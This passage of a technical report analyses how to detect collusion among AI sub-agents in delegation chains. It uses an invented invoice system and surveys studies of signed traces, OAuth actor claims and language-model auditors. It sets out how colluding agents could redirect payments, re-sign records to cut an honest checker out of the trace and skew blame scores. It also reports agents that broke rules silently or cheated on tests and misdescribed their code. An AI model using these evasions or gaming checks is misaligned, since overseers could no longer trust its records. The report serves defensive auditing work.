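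Idowu and colleagues warn that limiting communication also hinders legitimate cooperation, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. When they added an agent that relayed messages unchanged, the agents proposed fewer prohibited actions but also completed fewer permitted ones. A drop in misconduct after a channel is closed may therefore only mean that the agents are getting less done.

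The overspend and the redirected payment need no messages between sub-agents, so closing channels doesn't prevent them.

### Dividing duties among agents

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies separation of duties to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, a gate approves or refuses it by fixed rules, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the record on a schedule.

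The main test used 117 disguised dangerous commands, such as ones with a protected file's path spelled unusually, and 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Dangerous commands that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change. It accounts for the entire last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, and for all the refusals of ordinary tasks. Jing explicitly credits the sandbox, which is useful because a designer who copied only the four roles would get 30.8%, not 7.7%.

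The last row comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation matched the real percentage better than it matched the individual cases, since it predicted none of these 5.

Telling a model to ask for approval was no substitute. Three models with that instruction permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations between them.

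The tests also exposed two faults that any approval system could have. In an early version, an agent could get a file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. The system now ties each approval to the exact bytes of the file and checks them again before running it, which raised the share of swaps it stopped from 61.3% to 90.3%. Agents could also reuse old approvals until Jing made each one valid only once. An approval in the invoice system should likewise name the supplier and the full account number, and expire after one use. Otherwise the Editor could get a genuine account approved and then enter another.

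This is good evidence for placing a check outside the model. It is only indirect evidence about dividing duties among sub-agents, because the gate is an ordinary program that can't collude and Jing's study excludes collusion between agents.

Separation of duties may offer much less protection when the approver is a language model. Jing quotes a warning by the company Kovrr that "separation of duties works because a human cannot approve their own request", whereas agents can, by passing the request through one another. If the Editor asks a second sub-agent to approve a change and both rely on the same forged supplier letter, the second approval is not an independent judgement. The same is true if the approver takes its instructions from the agent requesting approval.

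### Changing the partners

Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating which agents work together, which model versions they use and which systems oversee them. Public bodies rotate staff so that officials don't grow too close to the firms they supervise, and collusion in markets tends to need a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The paper doesn't test rotation among agents. It cites a 2025 study by Keppo and others that found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more of them and their algorithms differed. That finding supports variety more directly than rotation.

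A sub-agent that exists for an hour has little time to build a relationship, so the benefit would have to come from uncertainty. Suppose that the company has five possible approvers, one of which is dishonest, and picks one at random after the Editor submits a change. The change then has a one in five chance of reaching the dishonest approver. If the Editor may resubmit after each refusal, its chance over five attempts rises to

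$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^5 \approx 67\%,$$

so a refusal has to close the request. The calculation also assumes that the approvers fail independently. If all five run on the same model and read the same forged letter, picking among them changes nothing. Rotating the Payers doesn't help against the redirected payment either, because an honest Payer will send the money to whatever account is on file.

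### The invoice system redesigned

The company can now change its system one step at a time. It first adds the shared balance, and then a Checker, a seventh sub-agent that must approve each change of bank details. Next, it gives the final decision on these changes to someone outside the delegation chain, such as a finance employee. Last, it replaces the Mailer's free text with the form. The table gives the smallest coalition for each joint act, assuming the orchestrator is honest.

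| Design | Redirect a payment | Leak the ledger by email | Overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (Editor, any Payer) | 2 (Reader, Mailer) | 3 (all Payers) |
| With a shared balance | 2 | 2 | No group of sub-agents can |
| With a Checker as well | 3 (Editor, Checker, any Payer) | 2 | No group of sub-agents can |
| With an outside approver as well | No group of sub-agents can without the approver | 2 | No group of sub-agents can |
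| With the email form as well | No group of sub-agents can without the approver | Only small signals, to suppliers on file | No group of sub-agents can |

Adding the Checker raises the number of dishonest agents needed to redirect the payment from one to two. If the Editor can deceive the Checker with a forged letter, the number stays at one. The total number of agents involved rises from two to three, but this overstates the improvement because the Payer can be honest in either case.

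The Checker also doesn't protect against a compromised orchestrator, because the orchestrator writes the instructions for the Editor, the Checker and the Payers and can choose what evidence the Checker receives. The shared balance still applies, because the payment service keeps it and the orchestrator can't change it.

An outside approver protects against the orchestrator too, provided that the supplier file rejects any change not signed with the approver's key and no agent in the chain can reach that key. The approver also needs a source of information other than the orchestrator's summary, since an employee who only reads the summary and clicks "approve" adds little protection. For example, the employee can telephone the supplier, using the number in the original contract, to find out who owns the account.

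Such calls take time, and a grant that lasts an hour may expire before the supplier answers. The company can limit the delay by requiring approval only for serious or irreversible actions. Muruaga does this with a score that combines how irreversible an action is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data are:

$$I(a) = w_\rho\,\rho(a) + w_\beta\,Bl(a) + w_\sigma\,Se(a)$$

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval for that action alone. A change of bank details should score high because it determines where later payments go, even though it moves no money itself. If the company scored only the $1,900 payment, the approver might never hear of the change.

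The redesign covers only the three joint acts on the company's list. The Reader could still report a paid invoice as due, and a Payer could pay it again. The second payment would stay within the balance and go to the supplier's real account, so it would not require approval. A dishonest supplier could then keep the money, unless the payment service also checked which invoices the company had already paid.

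## Recording who delegated to whom

If the redesigned invoice system pays an invoice twice, an auditor has to work out which agent gave authority to which, and what each one did with it. This requires a delegation record, which stores who delegated what to whom, when and why, along with the requests and results that followed.

### What each entry must hold

Here is a complete entry for the grant to Payer 1, with the use an auditor has for each part:

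| Part of the entry | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Orchestrator, with its public key | Trace a bad grant to the agent that made it |
| Delegatee | Payer 1, with its public key and model version | Tell Payer 1 from Payer 2, and find agents that run on the same model |
| Scope | Pay suppliers on file, up to $2,000, until 10 a.m. | Check whether any request exceeded the grant |
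| Purpose | Pay invoices due today | Compare the stated reason with the requests |
| Time | 9:02 a.m. | Put grants and requests from different branches in order |
| Link to the entry before | Hash of the accounts system's grant to the orchestrator | Notice a missing or altered entry |
| Requests and results | 9:20 a.m., pay the supplier $1,900 into account X: allowed, paid | Connect the payment with the Editor's change to account X |

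The last row is the most useful for exposing a redirected payment. The grants to the Editor and Payer 1 have only the orchestrator in common, but their requests share a supplier and an account number. The log therefore has to record the values in each request as well as the tool's name. Its entries should also come from the payment service and the supplier file, because a dishonest Payer might not report its own requests accurately.

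### Nested actor claims in OAuth

The weakest record in common use comes from OAuth, the standard that most web services use to give programs limited access to an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693, defines how a service swaps one token for another. In its example, service 77 calls service 16 on a user's behalf, and service 16 then needs something from service 26. Service 16 sends the token it received to an authorization server, which returns a new token for use at service 26. The new token can contain an actor claim, written "act", that names service 16 as the current actor. A second actor claim nested inside the first names service 77. Longer chains add more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

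An auditor learns little from this beyond the actors' names and their order. The standard limits an actor claim to facts about identity and excludes expiry times, which have no meaning there. The token therefore records the scope and expiry of the newest grant, but not the scope service 77 held, or when or why it delegated. The server can also choose to issue an impersonation token, which does not name the actor, and service 26 then cannot distinguish service 16 from the user. Prakash's statement that token exchange leaves "no record of the original authorization chain" is right about impersonation but overstates the problem for a server that nests the claims.

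The standard requires a service that receives the token to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". A payment service that follows this rule can't refuse a payment on the grounds that an agent it distrusts appears further back in the chain. An auditor may still read the earlier names afterwards, but has to rely on the server's record of them because the standard doesn't require earlier actors to sign anything.

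*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 report to the standard's working group, describes how the server itself may sign a false record of delegation. Suppose agent X works for Alice and agent N works for Bob. X obtains a credential that identifies N and presents it to the server with Alice's token. Both the credential and the token are valid, and the standard does not require the server to check that they belong to the same task. The server can therefore sign a new token recording that Alice's authority passed through X to N. The report is one person's analysis of the standard's text, written with the help of AI models, and it includes no test on a real server.

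Whether the resulting record is false depends on how X got the credential. If N gave X the credential, and with it Alice's authority, the record is accurate, even though neither Alice nor Bob approved the transfer. If X copied the credential from a log, the record names N, which had no part in the transfer. This second case is worse for an investigation into collusion because it adds an innocent agent to the suspected coalition.

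The standard has an optional claim, "may_act", that lets Alice's token list the agents allowed to act for her. This stops X from adding an agent that isn't on the list, but not from adding a listed agent that is part of the plan. The splicing report also suggests that the server keep its own ledger of delegations, or that each step produce a signed receipt. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a proposal for such receipts, defines coverage as complete when every visible actor in the token has one matching receipt. Coverage can therefore be complete even if the token leaves out an actor, because that actor would need no receipt.

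### The Verified Execution Trace

When steps are signed, an auditor no longer has to rely on one server's record. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol with signed steps, the Verified Execution Trace, for agents that belong to different operators and have no orchestrator. Each agent does what it can of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice.

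The user starts by signing a message with the task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. At step $i$, agent $A_i$ writes the message

$$m_i = (\text{ID},\ ts_i,\ i,\ D,\ A_i,\ A_{i+1},\ Q_c,\ Q_r,\ \mathcal{P},\ H(m_{i-1})).$$

In each message, ID identifies the task, $ts_i$ is the time, $D$ is the deadline and $\mathcal{P}$ lists the allowed agents. $A_i$ is the sender and $A_{i+1}$ is the receiver. $Q_c$ is the work $A_i$ has just completed, and $Q_r$ is the work it passes on. The final item is the hash of the previous message. $A_i$ signs the hash of its own message, adds the message and the signature to the trace, and sends the whole trace to $A_{i+1}$.

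Each message contains a hash of the previous message, including the hash inside it, so the latest message depends on every earlier message. If someone later changes a word in $m_2$, its hash no longer matches the one stored in $m_3$.

Before doing any work, the receiver checks that:

- the signature on the latest message is valid, or, in the stricter mode, that every signature and every hash in the trace is valid;
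- the message names the right sender and receiver, and both are on the user's list;
- the task, deadline and list of agents are the same as in the message the user signed;
- the deadline has not passed, the time on the message is plausible, and the step number matches its place in the trace;
- the receiver has not already accepted this step of this task.

The receiver rejects the message if any check fails. The last agent returns the result to the user with the full trace, and an auditor can recheck all of it.

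Laws and colleagues prove three main results about what the auditor can conclude. The first, integrity, is that an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a trace that passes the audit and either contains a message in an honest agent's name that the agent never signed or changes which message comes directly before an honest agent's message. Either would require a forged signature or two different messages with the same hash.

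The second result lets an auditor detect afterwards that an agent signed two versions of one step, though the protocol cannot prevent it. An honest agent accepts each step of a task only once, so it signs at most one message in reply. If the auditor holds two different messages with valid signatures from the same agent, for the same task and step, the agent is dishonest. That agent won't volunteer the second version, so the auditor can ask every agent on the user's list for every version of the trace it has seen.

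The third result covers tasks that never finish. When a task misses its deadline, the auditor takes the longest valid trace that any agent can supply and looks at its last delegation. At least one of the sender and the intended receiver is dishonest. The auditor can't tell which, so it puts both in the blame set, the agents that an audit names as possibly responsible for a violation. It also puts both there when a receiver complains of an invalid signature, since either the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying about a good one.

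This protocol needs two adjustments before an orchestrator with several sub-agents can use it. First, it must handle work that branches, as it does in the invoice system. Laws and colleagues describe a version that does this by replacing step numbers with references to earlier messages. Second, it needs a new way to detect double signing, because their argument relies on step numbers and they don't restate it for branching tasks. An honest orchestrator in the invoice system signs six different messages under the same grant, so signing several messages under one grant is no longer evidence of dishonesty. One solution would be for each agent to number everything it sends during a task. Two different messages with the same number would then expose a dishonest sender, and a gap in the numbers would point to a withheld message.

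The other adjustment concerns tools. Laws and colleagues describe their trace as a record of every action in the system, but the messages contain only what each agent reports about its own work. A payment appears in the trace if the Payer mentions it. The three formats therefore leave different gaps for other logs to fill:

| Part of the entry | OAuth nested actor claim | AIP blocks | Verified Execution Trace |
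|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator and delegatee | Names of the actors, in order | Both | Both |
| Scope | Newest grant only | Every grant | Allowed agents and deadline, but no permissions for tools |
| Purpose | None | A short text | The work passed on |
| Time | Newest grant only | Expiry | Time of each message |
| Link to the entry before | Nesting, without separate signatures | Chained signatures | Hash of the previous message |
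| Requests and results | None | Optional report with a hash of the result and its cost | Each agent's own account of its work |

### What the trace proves when agents collude

Laws and colleagues allow for several malicious agents in one system but assume, both in the attacks they test and in their proofs, that these agents do not collude. A designer who worries about collusion has to recheck the proofs without that assumption.

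The integrity result holds however many agents collude, because its proof depends only on the honest agents' keys and the hash function. A coalition can't change an honest agent's message or insert a different message before it. But the result doesn't guarantee that messages are true, and it doesn't cover anything that two coalition members sign for each other.

Suppose the Editor passes work directly to Payer 1. The Editor sends the message "Account X is ours, so pay before noon", but signs a different one for the record, "The supplier has changed banks and the letter is on file". Payer 1 accepts the signed version. The signature is valid, the hashes match and no third party saw the real message.

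Honest agents nearby limit how much two colluding agents can invent. What the two claim to have received must match the message that the last honest agent before them signed. They must also finalize their part of the record before passing the work to the next honest agent, whose message contains a hash that fixes everything earlier. Their timestamps must fall between those of the honest messages on either side. These limits weaken towards the end of the chain. If the last agent is colluding, the colluders can keep rewriting their part until they deliver the result.

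Colluding agents can also cut honest agents out of the record. Suppose the task goes from the orchestrator to the Editor, then to the Checker, which reviews changes to bank details, and then to Payer 1. The honest Checker writes that the supplier's letter looks forged. Payer 1 tells the Editor about the warning, and the Editor signs a second version of its own step, addressed to Payer 1 instead of the Checker.

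| Step | What happened | What the final trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The accounts system gives the task to the orchestrator | The same |
| 1 | The orchestrator passes it to the Editor | The same |
| 2 | The Editor sends the change to the Checker | The Editor sends the change to Payer 1 |
| 3 | The Checker tells Payer 1 not to pay | Payer 1 reports to the accounts system that it has paid |

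The final trace passes every cryptographic check in the audit. The user's list allows agents to take part but doesn't require them to, so the Checker's absence breaks no rule. Payer 1 couldn't have bypassed the Checker alone, because the Editor's original message is addressed to the Checker and Payer 1 can't sign a new one in the Editor's name. The assumption of no collusion therefore rules out this attack.

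But the Checker still has the Editor's first message. Together with the final trace, it gives the auditor two versions of step 2 that the Editor signed. The result about double signing therefore applies, since its proof doesn't depend on the number of attackers either. There is no equally strong evidence against Payer 1, which can claim that the Checker's message never arrived. The auditor would then have to put both Payer 1 and the Checker in the blame set.

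An auditor who reads only the final trace will miss all of this evidence. The auditor has to collect records from every agent that was allowed to take part, including those the trace doesn't mention, such as the Checker.

The auditor's list also has to include tools and services. Laws and colleagues observe that a hidden branch of the work can't affect the result if it never reaches an honest agent or the user, which is true when the task produces only an answer. But when agents can act through tools, the Editor and a Payer could run a branch that no honest agent ever sees and still move $1,900. The only trustworthy evidence would be in the supplier file and the payment service's records.

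How much a coalition can falsify depends on how many recorded links have a member at both ends. In a single chain in which each agent appears once, $c$ colluding agents have at most $c - 1$ such links. In the invoice system, the orchestrator is at one end of all six delegations. If it is honest, no recorded link has colluding agents at both ends, however many sub-agents collude. If it colludes with $k$ sub-agents, $k$ links do. This is a reason to have the software that runs the agents log their messages, so that every link has an independent record. Even then, the log would miss communication through other channels, such as a file that the Reader leaves for the Mailer.

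Collusion does the most damage to blame sets. For bad signatures, Laws and colleagues suggest keeping a reputation score. Over time, a dishonest agent should appear in many blame sets, while its honest neighbours appear in few. This works against a single liar, but three colluding agents could each claim that the Checker had sent them an invalid message. The Checker would then appear in three blame sets and each accuser in only one, so the score would point to the only honest agent of the four. The colluding agents would also never accuse each other, which would improve their scores further.

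A coalition can also choose who is blamed for a delay. An agent can stall a task by passing it to an accomplice, which signs a delegation to an honest agent but never sends the delegation. The blame set then contains the accomplice and the honest agent, but not the agent that began the delay. It still includes at least one dishonest agent, as the proof requires.

### Who signs, and with whose key

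In AIP, the agent that did the work signs its own completion block. Prakash calls these blocks self-reported and acknowledges that an agent can misstate its result or cost. The blocks are optional, so a missing one isn't suspicious.

AIP offers two stronger levels, in which either the delegator or an outside party, such as a human reviewer or an audit service, can check the result independently and add a signature. The delegator's signature is useful when only the sub-agent is dishonest. If the orchestrator and Payer 1 collude, the orchestrator will sign whatever Payer 1 reports, and the record will look better supported than it is. For a payment, the best second signature would come from the payment service, which knows the amount and the account and gains nothing from the fraud.

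The completion block stores a hash of the result, not the result itself. An auditor with a copy of the result can confirm that it is the one the agent reported, but the hash is of little use if nobody kept a copy.

When an orchestrator creates a temporary sub-agent, AIP has the orchestrator generate the sub-agent's key pair. The public key serves as the sub-agent's identity and is not registered anywhere else. An orchestrator that keeps a copy of the secret key can sign as the sub-agent, so a signature from "Payer 1" means that either Payer 1 or the orchestrator signed. This also undermines the result about double signing. A dishonest orchestrator could sign two versions of a step in Payer 1's name, and an auditor who relied on the theorem would wrongly blame Payer 1. Laws and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every public key correctly belongs to one agent.

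The orchestrator could invent sub-agents by generating five keys, using them to sign a made-up conversation and presenting a chain in which five parties appear to agree. To prevent this, the software that runs the agents should have each sub-agent's process generate its own key and release only the public half. It should also record which process and model held the key, because auditors can't tell that from the key alone once the sub-agent is gone.

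Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested what happens when participants share a key. They used Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, and an invented insurance claim that passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Every agent signs its own requests with its own key. The record of what the patient authorized has weaker protection, a message authentication code, which is a short value computed from the record and a secret key. Checking the code takes the same key, so anyone who can check the record can also write a new one.

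In the test, the hospital's agent had this shared key, as the design intends. It changed the authorized maximum from €120 to €9,000, computed a new code, and sent the claim on under its own signature. The claim passed every check, and the insurer's agent accepted it. The code proved that the record came from someone with the key, but not that the amount was still the one the patient's agent had written.

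The same prototype rejected 14 of 15 other attacks, including altered requests, replayed messages and a false sender. The attack it accepted expanded the hospital's scope to include approving the reimbursement. The delegation path check only compared the participants with the expected list, not whether each scope stayed within the previous one. Donno and colleagues tested that check in isolation, so the result is evidence of a missing rule, not of a complete break-in.

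They recommend designs in which the originator's signature stays with the record, each delegation has its own signature, or an intermediary can only reduce authority. They give macaroons, an older type of token that holders can restrict, as an example of the last design. But macaroons may be a poor choice for an audit trail because, as Prakash points out, checking one requires the root secret, so every verifier could also forge one. Public-key signatures are safer when a verifier might belong to the coalition, because anyone can check them without being able to create them.

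### Where to keep the record and what it costs

An AIP token carries its own delegation record, but that doesn't make the record available to an auditor. Payer 1 sends its token with the payment request and adds the completion block after the work is done, so the payment service never receives that block. The finished tokens stay with six sub-agents that disappear within the hour. The auditor in the Verified Execution Trace has the same problem, because a sub-agent that no longer exists can't hand over the messages it received. So something other than the agents has to save each message as it arrives.

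A sensible arrangement is to keep the records in a store outside the delegation chain, where no agent can change or delete entries. The payment service, the supplier file and the mail service each record what they received and did. The software that runs the agents records the messages it carries, and the store also holds the agents' own signed statements. The auditor can then compare an agent's claims with what the services and software recorded. The orchestrator should have no more power over the store than any sub-agent.

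Administrators of the store can also delete entries. A chain of hashes reveals a deletion in the middle, but an administrator who deletes the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash every few minutes to an outside party, such as its bank. Systems that prevent reuse of old approvals also need lasting storage. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, each agent kept its list of used approvals in working memory, and a restart erased it.

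The cryptography takes little time. Each AIP delegation block adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a token with five blocks takes less than a millisecond. Donno and colleagues measured a median of 5.11 milliseconds for their full set of protections on one computer, without network delays. With those protections, the message grew from 513 bytes to 3,870. Laws and colleagues found the overhead negligible for tasks that took about 45 seconds, and recommend checking the whole trace at every step.

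Size could matter more on long tasks. Since every agent forwards the whole trace, a task with $n$ messages transmits

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

copies of messages in total. For 10 messages this is 55, and for 100 it is 5,050. If the messages contain documents, it is cheaper to send only hashes and keep the documents in the store.

Sending hashes also helps with privacy, which is the larger problem. A trace that contains everyone's completed work gives each agent the results of all the agents before it. If the Reader's output reaches the Mailer this way, the record itself leaks the ledger, and the two agents don't need to collude. But a plain hash isn't enough to hide a short value. An amount of up to $5,000, to the cent, has only 500,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The sender should therefore hash the amount together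 with a long random number, and put the amount and the number in the store for the auditor.

The OAuth standard advises services to put only necessary information in a token, and it allows a pseudonym in place of the user's name. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a token disclose all of the chain, part of it or only the current actor. The payment service may need only the current actor, but an auditor looking for a coalition needs the full chain, so a complete record must be kept separately when the token discloses less. If a step has to be removed before the record is shared, the splicing report recommends leaving a signed note in its place. Without the note, an auditor can't tell whether the step was removed for privacy or to hide a member of the coalition.

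## Reading the audit trail for signs of collusion

In-scope collusion leaves no refused request for an auditor to start from, so the auditor has to look for connections between permitted ones. A workable order is:

1. Join all the branches of one task into a single log.
2. Compare each agent's stated purpose with the calls it made.
3. Follow data from what one agent read to what another wrote.
4. Look for delegations that the task didn't need and for agents that repeatedly act in combination.
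5. Look for an innocent explanation.

The invented log below records the redirected payment in the original invoice system. The supplier is Harlow Paper, its old account is W, and its new account is X.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Agent software | Orchestrator creates the Reader, the Mailer and three Payers. Payer 1's purpose is "Pay invoices due today" |
| 9:05 | Ledger | Reader lists ten invoices due, including $1,900 to Harlow Paper |
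| 9:07 | Agent software | Orchestrator creates the Editor, with the purpose "Record changes of bank" |
| 9:10 | Supplier file | Editor changes Harlow Paper's account from W to X |
| 9:11 | Agent software | Editor sends Payer 1 the message "Harlow Paper is ready" |
| 9:14 | Payment service | Payer 2 pays another supplier $1,800 |
| 9:20 | Payment service | Payer 1 pays Harlow Paper $1,900 into X |
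| 9:25 | Mail service | Mailer tells Harlow Paper that payment is on its way |

### Working through the log

To join the branches, the auditor collects every entry that belongs to the accounts system's original grant and sorts them by time. Neither agent's token mentions the other agent, but a search of the joined log for "Harlow Paper" finds five of the eight entries, and a search for account X finds the change and the payment. The services' clocks may disagree, so the auditor should also check the order of events. Here the change must have come before the payment, because the money could only go to X once X was on file.

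The calls match their stated purposes. Payer 1 was supposed to pay invoices due that day, and this invoice is on the Reader's list. The Editor was supposed to record changes of bank, and it recorded one. But recording a change implies that a supplier asked for it, and the log contains no such request. Gaps like this are worth looking for because a careful coalition will make only calls that match its stated purposes.

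The agents' explanations can help a reviewer if the software stores them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which agents broke a rule by recommending a vendor without the required certificate. In 96.0% of them, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. In the other 4.0%, the agent argued only from cost, quality or delivery, so its reasoning gave a reviewer no sign of the violation. The share of violations in which the agent didn't mention the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and the models that obeyed the rule most often were not the ones that mentioned it most often when they broke it.

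Final reports seem less reliable than reasoning. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), language models cheated on programming tests by writing code that passed but broke the specification. Only 30% explained the conflict clearly, and more than a fifth described the code as if it followed the specification. The two experiments used different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to store the reasoning as well as the report. Neither experiment involved collusion. The Editor breaks no rule by changing an account number, so an auditor may find no mention of a rule in its reasoning.

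The third step is to trace the data. Account X first appears in the log when the Editor enters it, and none of the Editor's logged reads contain it. The number must have come from the orchestrator's full instructions, a document nobody logged or an unrecorded channel. For a leaked ledger, the auditor would search in the other direction, checking the Mailer's emails for entries that the Reader read. A text search will miss anything the agents have encoded.

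The log also contains a delegation that the task may not have needed. The company can pay invoices without an Editor unless a supplier has changed banks, yet the orchestrator created one five minutes after the others. The auditor should read the orchestrator's instructions to the Editor and find out what prompted them.

Recurring pairs are harder to interpret. Suppose Payer 1 made 9 of the last 12 payments that followed a change of bank details. If each payment went to one of the three Payers at random, the chance of a given Payer making at least 9 of the 12 would be about 0.4%. But the orchestrator may simply give Payer 1 the first few suppliers in the alphabet. "Payer 1" is also a new sub-agent every hour, so only the role, with its model and instructions, recurs. Searching other tasks for account X might reveal more, because unrelated suppliers rarely share a bank account.

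The last step is to look for an innocent explanation. Harlow Paper may have sent a letter that an employee passed to the orchestrator outside the logged system, in which case every entry is routine. The auditor can call the supplier and ask whether X is its account.

Before that call, the findings fall into three groups:

| Strength | Findings |
|---|---|
| The log proves, if the services' records are sound | Someone with the Editor's key changed the account to X. Someone with Payer 1's key then paid $1,900 into it. Both requests were within scope. |
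| The log suggests | Account X came from a source outside the log. The Editor expected Payer 1 to act once the change was in place. |
| The log cannot show | Who owns X. Whether Payer 1 knew that anything was wrong. Whether the two agents also used an unrecorded channel. |

If the supplier says that X isn't its account, the company knows that somebody redirected the payment but doesn't yet know whether any agents colluded. A forged letter may have deceived the Editor, or a dishonest Editor may have used an honest Payer. The two agents may have planned it together, or a compromised orchestrator may have directed both. The 9:11 message fits all four, because an honest Editor might also write "Harlow Paper is ready" after updating a record.

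### A language model as the auditor

People can't read every log this closely, so designers have tried giving the job to language models. Laws and colleagues added such an auditor to the Verified Execution Trace. The auditor first checks the signatures and hashes. A program then reduces each step to four items: the task the agent received, the part it did itself, its result and the part it passed on. The summary also includes the number of steps and the total time. A language model, gpt-6.1-sol, reads this summary and names the malicious agent.

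In the test, teams of four agents solved puzzles in which each agent held only some of the necessary facts. One agent, chosen at random, carried out one of 13 attacks. The attacks produced wrong answers, wasted time and money, or extracted private information from the other agents. Each attack had 20 tasks, with 5 trials per task.

Laws and colleagues scored the blame sets in two ways. Recall is the share of cases in which the blame set included the malicious agent. Precision gives less credit for a larger set. If $A_m$ is the malicious agent and $B$ is the blame set, the precision for one case is

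$$\frac{1}{|B|} \text{ if } A_m \in B, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Average recall was 98% and average precision was 83%. The gap comes entirely from four attacks that tampered with the record or the task. The receiving agents caught these during the work because a cryptographic check failed. A failed check implicates the agents at both ends of the link, so precision for these attacks is 50%. For the other nine attacks, the model always named one agent, correctly in about 97% of cases on average. It did worst, at 83%, when the malicious agent passed on a wrong intermediate result, which can look like an honest mistake.

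The wording of the auditor's prompt greatly affected its recall. On seven of the attacks, recall was 64% when the prompt asked which agent had made the mistake behind a wrong solution, and 96% when it described an adversary and its three possible goals. Recall rose most, from 14% to 100%, when one agent extracted another's stored memories. The team can still solve the puzzle correctly during such an attack, so an auditor looking for the cause of a wrong solution can miss it. The same could happen with the redirected payment, because no agent has to make a visible mistake.

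These are good results for finding the culprit after an attack, but they don't measure how well the auditor detects collusion. Every trace in the test contained an attack, so the test gives no false alarm rate. The paper describes the prompt as allowing for at most one adversary, but the actual prompt says that exactly one agent is an adversary and instructs the model to name someone even if no agent is obviously malicious. An auditor that followed these instructions on a harmless task would accuse an honest agent every time. The instruction is reasonable for the auditor's intended use, since Laws and colleagues designed it for users who already suspect a problem.

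The malicious agents also worked alone. If the Editor and Payer 1 colluded, an auditor allowed to name only one agent would leave the other in place. A test for collusion would need a prompt that allows any number of culprits, including none, and traces that include many harmless tasks.

### How many alarms would be false

False alarms matter because collusion is probably rare. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 tasks and 5 of them involve collusion. Its auditor detects 90% of collusive tasks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for delegation chains. On average, the auditor would flag $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ collusive tasks and $0.02 \times 9{,}995 \approx 200$ harmless ones. The chance that a flagged task is collusive is

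$$\frac{4.5}{4.5 + 199.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because even if it were perfect, only five of about 205 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.045%.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it also detects 90% of collusive tasks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, about four true alarms and four false ones remain. A phone call to the supplier is nearly independent because it draws on information outside the log. If the same model rereads the log, it will probably make the same mistake.

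The company can also narrow the search before the first check. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 tasks include a change of bank details followed by a payment to the same supplier, and that all five collusive tasks are among them. At the same rates, an auditor that read only these 300 would raise about six false alarms and four or five true ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because harmless tasks in this group look more suspicious than the average task. The narrower search would also miss the leaked ledger and the overspend, which need separate rules.

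Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find a similar problem in an economic model of a regulator that monitors firms. If there are too few people to review what the AI flags, more monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations. The false-alarm rate then matters as much as the intensity of detection. In the example, if a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each alarm, the false alarms alone would take about 67 hours.

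*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) does include harmless runs. To reduce cost, a gate selects which runs get a full audit by a language model. The method was tested on two simulated multi-agent systems, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs. The audits found the harmful actions and used over 80% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). The gate sent one harmless run to the full audit in the first system and none in the second.

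Ten harmless runs are too few to estimate a low rate. A gate that wrongly forwarded a fifth of harmless runs would still have an 11% chance of forwarding none of the ten. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.045%, the experimenters would need about 6,700 harmless runs with no false alarms. Elsewhere in the same study, a version of the gated audit with one flagging criterion removed caught 63.0% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4.4% of safe ones. At those rates, the company would get about 440 false alarms for three true ones.

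The audit model also refused to assess some traces, apparently because its safety training discourages handling harmful content. This happened in 14 unsafe runs and one safe run, so a refusal is a reason for a person to review the trace.

### Measuring what a group gains

An auditor that looks for one culprit may overlook a pair whose members each behave normally. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, instead measure whether a group benefits at its team's expense. Their agents work together on tasks such as assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and running a hospital. Each task has a formula $F$ that scores the agents' combined choices $x$. If $x^*$ stands for the choices that the team makes in normal operation, a group counts as collusive by at least $\Delta$ when

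$$F(x^*) - F(x) \ge \Delta.$$

A coalition can also benefit without lowering the team's score. To detect this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the other agents' choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's average regret. If the coalition's two members each have a regret of 1 point and the other four agents each have a regret of 4, the coalition advantage is 3.

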